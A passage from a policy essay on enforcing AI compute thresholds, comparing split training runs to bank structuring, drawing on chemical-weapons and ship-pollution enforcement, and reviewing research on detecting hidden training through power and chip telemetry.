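The 1994 amendment made it easier to convict people like Ginsburg's business owner, but the government could already take their money without a conviction. Civil forfeiture for structuring had never required wilfulness. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used it to empty bank accounts based on deposit patterns, and owners had to go to court to try to get their money back.

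One of them was Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa and lost about $33,000 in 2013, although prosecutors never charged her with a crime. After the New York Times reported her case in October 2014, the IRS said it would generally stop seizing money from lawful sources, and the Justice Department restricted its structuring seizures in 2015. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that about nine in ten of the IRS cases it sampled involved lawfully earned money.

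Congress turned part of the new policy into law with the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. Structuring lawful money is still a crime, but the IRS may now seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to hide another crime. The IRS must also notify the owner, normally within 30 days, and the owner can ask for a prompt court hearing.

A compute law should copy the notice and hearing requirements but not the protection for lawfully obtained property. Most developers that split a run would use chips they had bought or rented legally, so that protection would rule out forfeiture in nearly every case. The law should instead require proof of intent to evade the rules before the government can keep a cluster. Wrongful seizures would also be rarer than in banking, because far fewer companies buy thousands of AI chips than deposit cash.

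### Four runs of 3×10^25

Suppose a law requires developers to report training above 10^26 operations. A developer carries out four runs of 3×10^25 each on 10,000 H100s. Each run takes about 87 days, so all four fit within a year, and together they total 1.2×10^26. (Under the EU's threshold of 10^25, each run would be large enough on its own.) Whether the developer has to report depends on what the law adds up:

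| What the law adds up | One model in four stages, each at a different provider | Four unrelated models at one provider | One model in four stages by four sister companies at one provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No report | No report | No report |
| Runs in the same model lineage | Report | No report | Report |
| Runs under common ownership in 12 months | Report | Report | Report |
| One customer's runs at one provider in 12 months | No report | Report | Report only if the provider knows the companies are related |
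| Runs under common ownership in one quarter | No report | No report | No report |

The lineage rule best fits the purpose of a threshold, because it measures the compute that went into one model. Two runs share a lineage if the second starts from the first one's trained parameters or learns from its output. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois already count later fine-tuning, so a developer that trained one model in four stages would probably exceed their thresholds. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a weaker definition. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that it apparently counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already above 10^26. The bill would therefore not have covered any of the four stages.

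A common-ownership rule also covers four unrelated models, such as a weather model and three modest chatbots. None of them is necessarily powerful, so their combined compute is a poor reason to require safety tests. But it can reasonably trigger a lighter duty, such as giving the authority a list of the company's large runs, which officials could then check for a shared lineage.

Banking law has a test for deciding when separate companies count as one. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) tells banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner. A bank can drop the presumption if, for example, the companies share staff and an address, or one repeatedly pays the other's bills. If two companies that count as one deposit $6,000 and $5,000 on the same day, the bank reports $11,000.

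Compute rules, unlike bank rules, should presume that companies with a shared owner are acting as one. Banks serve millions of small businesses, and the same presumption there would produce many useless reports. But 3×10^25 operations cost about $21 million at Heim and Koessler's rental price, and few corporate groups have several subsidiaries spending that much on training. The parent could rebut the presumption by showing that the subsidiaries share no models, engineers or training budget.

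A provider rule is the closest equivalent to the bank's duty. It has the same weakness, because each provider sees only its own customers. Its advantage is that the provider holds the invoices and has less reason than the developer to understate the total.

The aggregation period needs to suit the activity. A bank adds up deposits made in one business day, but 10,000 H100s complete less than 1/280 of the threshold in a day. A calendar year is long enough but has an arbitrary break. If the first run begins in July, two runs fall in each year and neither year's total exceeds 6×10^25. A rolling 12-month period avoids this problem. For a single model lineage, the count should have no time limit, because the model keeps what it learned in earlier stages.

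### Fine-tuning and reused models

Counting all fine-tuning would be impractical if everyone who modifies a model had to report. Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama at the end of 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, either at once or in total.

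They derive the figure from an earlier study of how a model's error falls as its training compute grows. The error in that study's data varies randomly by about 1%, so an improvement has to reach about 2% before anyone can be confident it is real. Under the study's formula, a 2% improvement requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up.

In the four-stage example, the second stage adds 100% to the compute already used, the third 50% and the fourth 33%, so every stage counts. But a developer could stay under the 15% cutoff by training a model with 9×10^25 operations and fine-tuning it with 1.2×10^25, and would owe no report although the total is 1.02×10^26. The 2% figure also measures whether an improvement is detectable, not whether it is dangerous. The paper cites a method that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks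 with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

The 15% rule makes more sense for people modifying a model they did not train. A university that spends a few thousand dollars adapting a public model should not have to report the 10^26 operations its developer used to train it. The EU's guidelines protect such users with a higher cut-off, one-third of the original compute. A developer that extends its own model does not need this protection, because it knows the model's full history and can add up the compute.

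Reuse is harder to count because developers can transfer one model's abilities to another without copying its parameters. Besides distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos discuss "kickstarting", in which a new model learns from a trained model's demonstrations and may eventually surpass it, and "reincarnation", in which developers use earlier models to speed up reinforcement learning. They also cover model expansion, in which developers enlarge a trained model instead of starting again. They recommend that regulators account for the compute these methods save, up to about tenfold for reuse and between 20% and 76% for expansion.

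These estimates are too uncertain for a criminal offence. With a tenfold adjustment, a reused model trained with 3×10^25 operations would count as 3×10^26 and be reportable. In one set of experiments charted in the paper, the best distilled models saved 60%, which would make the same run count as only 7.5×10^25. A developer can't be expected to know which figure a court will choose. The EU guidelines add the original model's compute to the distilled model's total, a method that relies on operations somebody performed and logged. If the original belongs to another company that keeps its figures secret, the developer should have to name that model, report its own training compute, and leave the rest to the authority.

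### What a purpose test would protect

Developers have ordinary reasons to train in separate runs. Engineers test a design on a small model before they commit to a large one. Some runs fail and have to be restarted. A provider may have 10,000 chips free for only three months, or a board may release money in stages and want to see results in between.

An aggregation rule can cover these cases without presuming wrongdoing. A developer whose total compute exceeds the threshold files a report, and pays a civil penalty if it forgets. The criminal offence should apply only if the developer split the work to avoid the report. A company that moved to a second provider because the first had run out of chips would then be safe from prosecution, even if it added up its runs incorrectly.

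The test is whether a developer split the work to evade the report, and a sympathetic reason for doing so is no defence. Under the law since 1994, Ginsburg's business owner would be guilty because she made smaller deposits so that the bank would not report them, however understandable her fear of an audit. Likewise, a developer that split a run to avoid reporting it would fail the test even if its reason was to keep its plans secret from competitors. The way to address that concern is to keep reports confidential.

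The offence should also require that the parts belong to one project and together exceed the threshold. Otherwise a prosecutor could use it against a company that lawfully avoided reporting by training a single model with 9×10^25 operations and stopping there. Companies will sometimes split a run for both commercial and evasive reasons. The structuring statute doesn't explain how to treat mixed purposes, but a compute law should. It could, for example, require proof that the developer would not have split the run without the reporting duty.

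The banking offence also bans causing a bank to file a false report or no report at all, and a similar ban would be valuable for compute. It would make a customer that gave a false name liable for the provider's resulting mistake, without penalising an honest provider. The export rule on remote access does not make the customer liable in this way.

### Records that link the runs

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare splitting training runs to bank structuring. They propose that compute providers add up each customer's large jobs, including jobs that follow one another and simultaneous jobs that exchange data, and flag the customer for inspection if the total exceeds the legal threshold. Providers would have to keep records of jobs far smaller than the reportable total. The paper suggests recording jobs from 10^24 operations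 upward if the legal threshold is 10^26, so each of the four runs would be 30 times the minimum for recording.

Providers already hold much of the information. According to Seferis and Fist, they know what hardware a customer requested and for how long, how much data went in and out, and how much energy the job used. Providers also keep names, billing addresses, payment details and IP addresses. Sharing these records with other providers or a central authority would make it possible to link runs that no single provider could link alone. To protect privacy, providers could replace legal names with customer codes. The main obstacle is political, because providers in different countries would have to join the same scheme.

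In the four-run example, each run would appear on an invoice for about 21 million H100-hours. If four sister companies received those invoices and one bank account paid them all, investigators would have good grounds to ask about common control. FFIEC describes similar clues in banking, such as cheques with consecutive numbers and the same handwriting. When a developer owns its chips, purchase records provide similar evidence because they show who paid and where the supplier delivered the chips.

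None of this proves that the runs produced one model. Providers generally don't collect a customer's code or training data, and four unrelated models could result in much the same invoices. Investigators would need the developer's files to show whether each run began with the parameters saved from the previous one. To prove purpose, they would need something like a budget that approved a single project of 1.2×10^26 operations before the developer divided it. A law should therefore require developers to keep training records for several years, so that a court can order them to hand the records over once the invoices have raised suspicion.

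The proposed system is designed to tolerate false alarms, which is sensible when a flag leads only to questions. But a flag would be a bad basis for seizing a cluster, just as deposit patterns were a bad basis for seizing a restaurant's revenue, because innocent activity can trigger it.

### Does distributed training defeat compute rules?

Distributed training spreads a single run over several sites. This doesn't change the developer's duty under a law that counts training compute, because a run of 1.2×10^26 operations is the same size in one building or fifty. A cluster-reporting law, however, has to count all the sites working on one task together, as the American remote-access rule does for linked data centres, and make one party responsible for the total. The developer is the obvious choice, because the owner of one site may not know about the others. An owner who knowingly helped hide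 the run could be liable in the same way as someone who helps structure bank deposits.

Researchers disagree about whether an authority could enforce such a rule. Seferis and Fist think it probably could, because sites training a model together normally have to exchange enormous amounts of data, which providers would notice. They accept that their method would fail if sites could train almost independently. Their evidence on this dates from 2024, when the experiments they cite had tested distributed training only on models of up to about a billion parameters.

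Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, is more pessimistic. He works at MIRI and simulated newer training methods, concluding that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold with hardware below every proposed monitoring threshold. He calls this an enforcement gap and expects it to grow. He estimates that the hardware would cost $31 million for a run at the EU's threshold and $3.8 billion for one at 10^26.

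The higher figure supports the case for compute rules as much as the case against them. In the simulation, the $3.8 billion run produces a model only about as good as one trained with 2.1×10^25 operations in a normal data centre. Rahman accepts that such costs are currently unattractive but thinks developers might pay them if regulation became a serious obstacle. The estimates are also uncertain because the simulation extrapolates by a factor of about 200 from the largest published run of this kind that he cites, which used 4.8×10^23 operations.

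The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they assume different kinds of developer. Seferis and Fist assume a developer that rents chips from one of a few large companies that keep good records and cooperate with the authorities, while Rahman assumes one that owns its hardware and keeps it at unregistered sites. Both could be right, in which case customer records would be enough for rented chips, but the law would need something else for privately owned ones.

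Rahman proposes mostly non-technical remedies. He thinks chip registries, whistleblower programmes, short-notice inspections and financial investigation would together make distributed training detectable again, but that monitoring internet traffic would achieve little. He would also have cluster thresholds count memory as well as speed, which he estimates would raise the cost of evading the rules at 10^25 operations by about half. On this view, distributed training makes enforcement more expensive but not impossible, provided that governments set up the registries and programmes, most of which don't yet exist.

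Whistleblowers are especially promising because running many sites takes many workers, any of whom could report the operation. Rahman points to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and to the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill passed by the Senate that would reward people for reporting illegal chip exports. He wants a similar programme for unauthorised training. But such rewards depend on large penalties. The same share of California's maximum fine for one violation would be $100,000 to $300,000, a modest sum for an engineer who risks a career in the industry. The Commission's own programme would pay nothing, because it requires penalties of more than $1 million.

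## Undeclared chemical sites and false ship records

Structuring law punishes people for evading a reporting requirement even when their money is lawful. Chemical weapons control and ship pollution law also make concealment itself an offence, but they deal with people who hide physical things, as the operator of a concealed cluster does. Neither requires proof that a company poisoned anyone or damaged a coast.

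### Which chemicals a company must declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. It cannot ban every ingredient, because many have ordinary uses. Phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, is now used to make plastics. Each member state therefore collects declarations from its chemical industry and passes them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which sends inspectors to check them.

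The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and a broad class of carbon compounds. The threshold for declaring a site is lowest for the chemicals that are most useful as weapons and have the fewest peaceful uses. The last column gives the number of British organisations that declared activity above the thresholds in 2025. These figures come from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

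| Class | Typical chemicals | Yearly amount that makes a site declarable | UK declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nerve and blister agents | 100 grams for research or medicine | 1 |
| Schedule 2 | Ingredients with limited industrial use | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 9 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 0 |
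| Discrete organic chemicals | Most other carbon compounds | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 66 |

Britain also collects reports on smaller quantities of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, with no lower limit, and sends the OPCW the national totals. The reports came from 253 organisations in 2025. They let officials see who is just below a threshold, which wouldn't be possible if reporting began at the threshold. Companies must also declare what they expect to do with scheduled chemicals the following year. Making or possessing a Schedule 1 chemical generally requires a licence, which eleven British organisations received in 2025.

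### Routine and challenge inspections

Routine inspections check whether a site's declaration is accurate. The American Chemical Society calls them "cooperative events" and counts more than 5,500 between April 1997 and June 2014. By then inspectors had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. Britain received five inspections in 2025. Three were at producers of discrete organic chemicals, or one for every 22 organisations that had declared such production. At one site the inspectors took samples for laboratory analysis.

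Routine inspections cover only declared sites. The treaty also allows challenge inspections, in which one member state asks the OPCW to search a site in another, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can block the request within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. Inspectors must give at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country. The state can then negotiate over the boundary of the search and hide secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must let the team into the site within 108 hours of its arrival in the country. Meanwhile, the team can check vehicles leaving the site.

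No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments may fear retaliation, or a search that finds nothing and clears the country they accused. They can also take milder steps, such as asking the convention's Executive Council to clarify a suspicious situation and calling for a special conference if their doubts remain after 60 days. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition that bombed Syrian sites in April 2018 should have requested an inspection instead.

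### From life in prison to a $5,000 penalty

The treaty binds states, so each one has to create offences for the people and companies under its control. Britain did this in 1996 and the United States in 1998:

| Conduct | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Making or possessing a chemical weapon | Up to life in prison | Any number of years in prison; life or death if someone dies |
| Failing to report or keep records | Fine | Civil penalty of up to $5,000, or up to one year in prison |
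| Giving false information | Up to two years in prison | Up to five years under the general law on false statements |
| Refusing or obstructing an inspection | Fine | Civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day, or up to one year in prison |

The UK's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* lets officials demand information by notice. Ignoring the notice without a reasonable excuse leads only to a fine, but knowingly giving a false answer can lead to prison. A company with something to hide therefore risks less by staying silent than by lying. This would be a serious flaw if the reporting offences were the only ones, but anyone hiding a chemical weapon also faces a life sentence.

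The same Act lets ministers make regulations requiring everyone who fits a certain description, such as producers of a listed chemical, to identify themselves. Under such regulations, a producer unknown to the government commits an offence if it fails to come forward, even if no one ever contacted it. This avoids the main weakness of American industrial surveys, which bind only the companies that receive one.

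It also gives bystanders a reason to come forward. People accused of possessing a chemical weapon have a defence if they prove that they had no reason to suspect what it was, or that they took all reasonable steps to inform the authorities as soon as reasonably practicable after they first suspected. A warehouse owner who finds one among a tenant's belongings is therefore much safer calling the police than ignoring it. A similar defence would suit landlords and compute providers who discover a concealed cluster.

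American penalties for hiding chemical activity are low and hard to impose. Federal law forbids only wilful failures to report, so officials have to prove wilfulness even for the $5,000 civil penalty. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section counts each day of refusing an inspection as a separate violation. If the same daily penalty of $25,000 applied to a cluster of 100,000 H100s, refusing inspection for all 29 days of a 10^26-operation run would cost $725,000, or about 1% of the price of renting the chips. If refused, officials can ask a judge for a search warrant, which probably matters more than the penalty. But the law also lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security, and AI developers with military contracts would probably want the same exemption.

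Prosecutions for failing to declare chemicals seem to be rare. The British report for 2025 mentions none and describes every inspection that year as free of unresolved issues. The best-known American prosecution for the weapons offence, *Bond v. United States*, arose from a personal dispute rather than a hidden factory. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on the car, letterbox and door of a woman who was having an affair with her husband, and the woman suffered a minor burn. In 2014 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because Congress had not clearly meant to cover such a local crime. Courts could also read a compute statute narrowly if it copied sweeping definitions from a treaty.

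### What Syria kept off its list

The lack of prosecutions could mean that companies comply, or that inspectors who visit declared sites rarely learn about other ones. Syria shows how much a determined government can hide. It joined the treaty in 2013 to avert air strikes after a chemical attack near Damascus, and declared 26 locations. The OPCW doubted for years that the list was complete. In 2021 its members suspended Syria's voting rights, but the suspension did not get inspectors into the undeclared sites.

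Inspectors gained access after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Information gathered since Assad's fall suggests that more than 100 further sites may have had links to his chemical weapons programme. Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026) reports that inspectors had visited over 20 locations by June, many of which Assad's government had kept closed.

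The new government has helped the OPCW. It says it has provided more than 100,000 pages of documents and access to witnesses (Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026)). In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first in Syria since 2014, and in November they found more equipment that had probably served the programme. The people responsible for enforcing Syrian law worked for Assad while he was hiding the weapons, but Syria's envoy to the OPCW now says the authorities have arrested 18 suspects, including former major generals (JNS's *Dozens more Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)).

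Similarly, nuclear inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites but learned of its secret enrichment programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Ordinary safeguards agreements mainly let the International Atomic Energy Agency account for nuclear material that a state has declared. The Additional Protocol, drafted in 1997, requires states that accept it to declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can seek access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for another building on a site they are already visiting. They can also take environmental samples outside declared sites, where tiny particles can reveal enrichment years later. National laws set the penalties. Britain's Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000, for example, makes it an offence to withhold the required information or to give false information.

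### A crime at sea and a false book in port

Oil and water collect at the bottom of a ship's engine room. Under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, a crew may pump this bilge water overboard only after equipment has removed nearly all the oil. Otherwise the crew must keep the waste on board and pay to unload it in port. Larger ships must log these operations in an Oil Record Book. Usually no one outside the ship sees an illegal discharge far from land, and the ship may be in another ocean before anyone notices the oil.

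The country whose flag a ship flies has the main right to prosecute offenses on the high seas, but it may have little interest in doing so. The United States implements MARPOL through the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that this Act does not allow prosecution of a foreign ship for dumping bilge water in international waters, although the dumping breaks international law. Prosecutors instead charge those responsible with bringing a false Oil Record Book into an American port.

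A knowing violation is a felony punishable by up to six years in prison, and civil penalties can apply whether or not the violation was knowing. In 2021 a chief engineer had oily water discharged from the tanker *Clipper Saturn* off Togo. Its operator later paid a $1.5 million fine in an American court for leaving the discharges out of the ship's oil record book, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Shipping Company Fined $1.5 Million for Oil Record Book Offense*.

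The leading case on this approach is *United States v. Jho*, which the Fifth Circuit decided in June 2008. Kun Yun Jho was chief engineer of the *Pacific Ruby*, a tanker registered in the Marshall Islands. Another engineer told the Coast Guard that the ship was discharging oil illegally and that Jho had tampered with its monitoring equipment. The Coast Guard inspected the ship in Texas, found nothing wrong and let it go, but found evidence supporting the tip at a later port call. Prosecutors charged Jho and the ship's owner with eight record-book offences, one for each time the ship had entered an American port with a false book.

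A district judge dismissed those eight charges because the entries had been made outside American waters. The appeals court reinstated them. The regulations require a ship to "maintain" an Oil Record Book, and Judge Emilio Garza held that this means ensuring the book is accurate, or at least not knowingly inaccurate, when the ship enters American waters. Otherwise a crew could falsify the whole book just before reaching port without committing an American offence. On this reading, the crime happens in port, where a country's power to enforce its own law is well established. The court did not decide whether eight visits counted as eight crimes, which could multiply the fine.

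Other appeals courts have followed. One upheld a $4.9 million fine in 2009, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Appellate Court Opinion Has Broad Implications for the Shipping Industry* (2009), and another read "maintain" the same way in *United States v. Korotkiy* (2024). But the wording of the duty can still exempt people. In its 2016 case, the Fifth Circuit threw out a chief engineer's conviction because the regulation applied the duty only to the master or other person in charge of the ship. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction of a surveyor, an outside inspector who certifies ships, although it found no earlier case in which prosecutors had used the statute against one. A compute law that relies on auditors could likewise make them liable for knowingly false certificates.

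### The $40 million penalty

Princess Cruise Lines, part of the Carnival group, received the largest penalty yet for deliberate pollution from ships. In December 2016 it agreed to plead guilty to seven felonies and pay $40 million (Reuters, 2016), and a judge in Miami imposed the sentence the following April. One of its ships, the *Caribbean Princess*, had been making illegal discharges since 2005.

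In August 2013 a newly hired engineer on a cruise ship saw the crew bypass the ship's pollution controls and release about 4,200 gallons of oily waste off England. He reported it to the British authorities and gave them photographs. Inspectors boarded the ship in England and again in New York, and both times crew members lied to them on the orders of senior engineers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Line Ordered to Pay $40 Million for Illegal Dumping*, other engineers had run clean seawater through the monitoring equipment during the discharge so the ship's digital record looked normal. The investigation found illegal practices on five ships.

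The judge also put the company on probation for five years, with outside audits and a court-appointed monitor. Those conditions proved at least as useful as the fine, since a company that can afford a large fine may still need monitoring for years afterwards. In 2019 Princess and its parent admitted violating the probation, partly by sending undisclosed teams to prepare ships for inspections, and paid another $20 million. Princess admitted a further violation in 2022.

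Later penalties are much smaller. On 28 August 2026 a court in Pennsylvania fined two companies connected with the container ship *MSC Samira III* a total of $1.75 million and gave them four years' probation. The Maritime Executive's *MSC Shipmanagement and HK Shipowner Plead Guilty in MARPOL Case* reports that the Coast Guard had detained the ship for three days over other problems in January 2025 and discovered the illegal discharges only when the ship returned to Philadelphia later that month.

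Individuals sometimes go to prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the captain of the *P/S Dream* received eight months and the chief engineer of the *Gannet Bulker* received a year and a day. Both sentences also covered obstruction of the investigation.

### Paying the crew to talk

Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties for violations*, a court can give up to half the criminal fine to a person whose information leads to a conviction. The engineer who reported Princess received $1 million, or 2.5% of the company's penalty. Other informants have received much larger shares. The National Whistleblower Center's *What is the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships?* counts 100 prosecutions between 1993 and 2017, in which courts awarded about $33 million to 205 whistleblowers, an average of about $161,000 each.

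The Center, which campaigns for such rewards and so has an interest in a high figure, credits whistleblowers with 76% of the successful cases. The individual cases support this figure. A crew member alerted the Coast Guard about the *P/S Dream*, and the *Gannet Bulker* investigation began with a message on social media. According to India Seatrade News, officers on the *Gannet Bulker* threatened or punished the whistleblower and backdated personnel reviews to make him look unreliable. Protection has to begin with the first message, because a reward years later does little for someone who has to finish the voyage with the people he reported.

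Inspections alone would have caught much less. The Coast Guard cleared the *Pacific Ruby* once despite having a tip, and Princess hid discharges on one ship for eight years. By 2008 the Justice Department had prosecuted about 80 shipowners and managers and 59 crew members in five years, according to a law firm's note published by the insurer West P&I. That shows it can win these cases regularly, but the number of prosecutions is a poor measure of compliance because court records leave out crews who discharge oil and never get caught. Estimating compliance would require random inspections or some other way of counting the ships the department misses.

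### What compute law could borrow

The most useful idea from shipping is to require a complete record and make it an offence to present a false one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2×10^26 operations in country B, then sells access to it in country A. Country A requires every developer that sells models there to keep a log of its large runs and certify it each year. If the developer certifies that its largest run took 9×10^25 operations, A can prosecute it for the false certificate. A still needs evidence of the run, but it avoids most of the jurisdictional problems in the Megaspeed case because it doesn't have to claim authority over the data centre in B.

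A log would also help against an established developer that hides a second model, which the disclosure statements in New York and Illinois would not reveal. If the log must list every large run, leaving one out makes it false. The law should specify which senior manager must certify the log. Otherwise, a court might acquit an engineer who falsified it, as the Fifth Circuit acquitted the ship's chief engineer.

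Developers that keep their models for internal research may never have to show A a certificate, unlike cargo ships, which have to enter ports to earn money. A can use methods from chemical law to deal with some of these developers, at least on its own territory. A government can require every owner of a large cluster to identify itself, as British ministers can with chemical producers, and collect brief reports from owners of clusters somewhat below the main threshold. It can also let inspectors enter undeclared sites with a judge's warrant. None of this requires a treaty. Challenge inspections have gone unused because they require one government to accuse another, but a domestic authority can investigate a company without doing so.

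Rewards for informants could also work for AI compute rules, but only with much larger fines than the state AI laws allow. A fine of 10% of the value of a $2.5 billion cluster would be $250 million, and even a 5% share of that would pay an informant $12.5 million.

The harder problem is that potential informants may not recognise the crime. An engineer who sees a pipe bypassing the pollution controls knows that something is wrong, but a technician installing 10,000 chips cannot tell whether the owner has reported the site. A government could fix this without publishing the whole register by giving each declared site a certificate to display at the entrance, with a number that workers can check.

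### What chips don't have in common with nerve gas

Chemical and nuclear inspectors can sometimes find out what happened at a site long after work has stopped, because production leaves residues. Training leaves no comparable trace on the chips, and an operator can stop a run, delete or move its files, and start serving customers on the same machines within hours. During the 108 hours that a challenged state can keep inspectors waiting, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 1.5×10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold, and then switch to other work.

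A large cluster's chips are hard to remove quickly. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, and inspectors waiting at the gate would notice the lorries needed to take them away. A short delay in admitting inspectors is therefore tolerable if the offence is running an unreported cluster. It could ruin a case that depends on what the cluster was training, because the operator could delete the records. Researchers have proposed technical checks on a chip's workload, but no international inspectorate uses them, whereas the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has been taking chemical samples and counting munitions since 1997.

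Chips are also general-purpose. A cluster of 10,000 H100s might be training a dangerous model or running a translation service. In this respect chips resemble discrete organic chemicals, for which the Chemical Weapons Convention sets a high threshold and requires little more than a declaration and occasional inspections. Nerve agents have so few peaceful uses that a government can require a licence for almost any amount. Citing chemical weapons as a precedent for licensing every large cluster relies on the rules for Schedule 1, which covers nerve agents and other products far more specialised than chips.

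A compute threshold also needs regular revision as algorithms improve, whereas a chemical threshold can stay fixed because a hundred grams of nerve agent is as deadly now as it was in 1997.

The largest difference for sentencing is whether the hidden activity is itself a serious crime. Chemical law can punish a missing declaration lightly because anyone who fails to declare a site in order to hide a weapon faces life in prison. No American or EU law makes training a very large model a similarly serious crime. Until one does, the penalty for hiding a cluster has to deter people by itself, and fines copied from the chemical statutes would be far too weak.

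Neither regime is much use against a government that hides its own cluster. Its prosecutors are unlikely to charge the people running the cluster, and foreign inspectors would need the government's permission to enter. Other governments could still restrict its chip supply and pressure it through trade, as the United States has done with Malaysia, but those measures would not depend on a criminal offence.

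## Experiments in detecting hidden training and hidden sites

Training leaves no residue for inspectors to sample afterwards, so researchers have tried to detect it with sensors while it is happening. These sensors only help at data centres that an authority already knows about. To find undeclared data centres, officials need other evidence, such as sales records, satellite images and witnesses.

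### Listening to a data centre's power supply

When thousands of chips train one model, they work in step. They calculate for a fraction of a second, then exchange results, which takes less power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. The site's power draw therefore rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Chips that answer users' questions (inference) also draw varying amounts of power, but usually without a steady rhythm.

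In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on the power supply could detect the rhythm of training. In a real run the rhythm drifts, because every chip waits for the slowest one, and overheating or a congested network can slow them all. Their program cuts the readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in each piece. It then looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one piece to the next. Physicists use the same technique to search for gravitational waves.

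The researchers simulated five-minute recordings of sites mainly running training and sites mainly running inference. With the alarm set to go off in 1% of the inference recordings, their test caught at least 96% of the training recordings when the operator wasn't trying to hide anything, even if the rhythm drifted a lot. A simpler test that looked for one fixed frequency caught 98% without drift but only 23% with moderate drift.

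The meter has to take at least two readings a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Billing meters typically record a total every 15 minutes or longer, so an authority would have to install its own meter.

An operator can try to disguise training by making its power draw less regular, but only one of the eight methods in the study hid much training from the new test. The strongest version of that method hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the test still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. Most of the runs it missed would have escaped detection however long the authority watched.

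In a trial on a language model, disguising the training also increased the compute needed to reach the same quality by 93%. At that rate, a run that would normally occupy 10,000 H100s for 290 days would take about 560 days. But the trial model had only 30 million parameters, so the extra compute needed for a frontier model could be quite different.

The study's main weakness is that its power readings were simulated, because companies keep measurements of whole data centres secret. Kimpson and colleagues based the simulated training on published figures, but they designed the simulated inference themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, false alarms will be more common.

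### Tests on real chips

NVIDIA's chips have built-in counters for power use, temperature, memory and data traffic. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, using up to eight chips at a time. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and the rest were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining. A program trained on the recordings detected whether a chip was training with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the non-training recordings. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases, where someone trying to evade detection had studied an earlier version of the program.

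The runs took about 117 chip-hours in total, an average of five minutes each. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A long run gives an authority many more chances to detect it, but also gives the operator more time to adapt.

The counters suit compute providers best, because a customer who rents chips usually doesn't control the underlying machine, and the provider can collect the readings without relying on the customer. But an operator that owns its chips could send the authority false readings. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method would then need tamper-resistant hardware, including a secure connection between the chip and the authority.

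Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electric current supplied to a single H200 chip instead of using the counters. They distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models their program had not seen. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports further measurements on the same type of chip. An operator can't falsify these measurements by altering the counter readings, but someone has to open the server and attach a probe to take them.

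### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an authority takes one five-minute power reading at each of 1,000 data centres that have declared only inference, and 5 of them are hiding training. A test with a 96% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would correctly flag about 5 sites and wrongly flag about 10 of the 995 honest ones. Only about one alarm in three would be correct, even though the test gives the right answer at about 99% of the sites, because there are far more honest sites than dishonest ones.

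The same calculation for the other tests gives:

| Test at 1,000 sites, 5 of them hiding training | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter for five minutes | 5 | 10 | 1 in 3 |
| Chip counters for 30 seconds | 5 | 30 | 1 in 7 |
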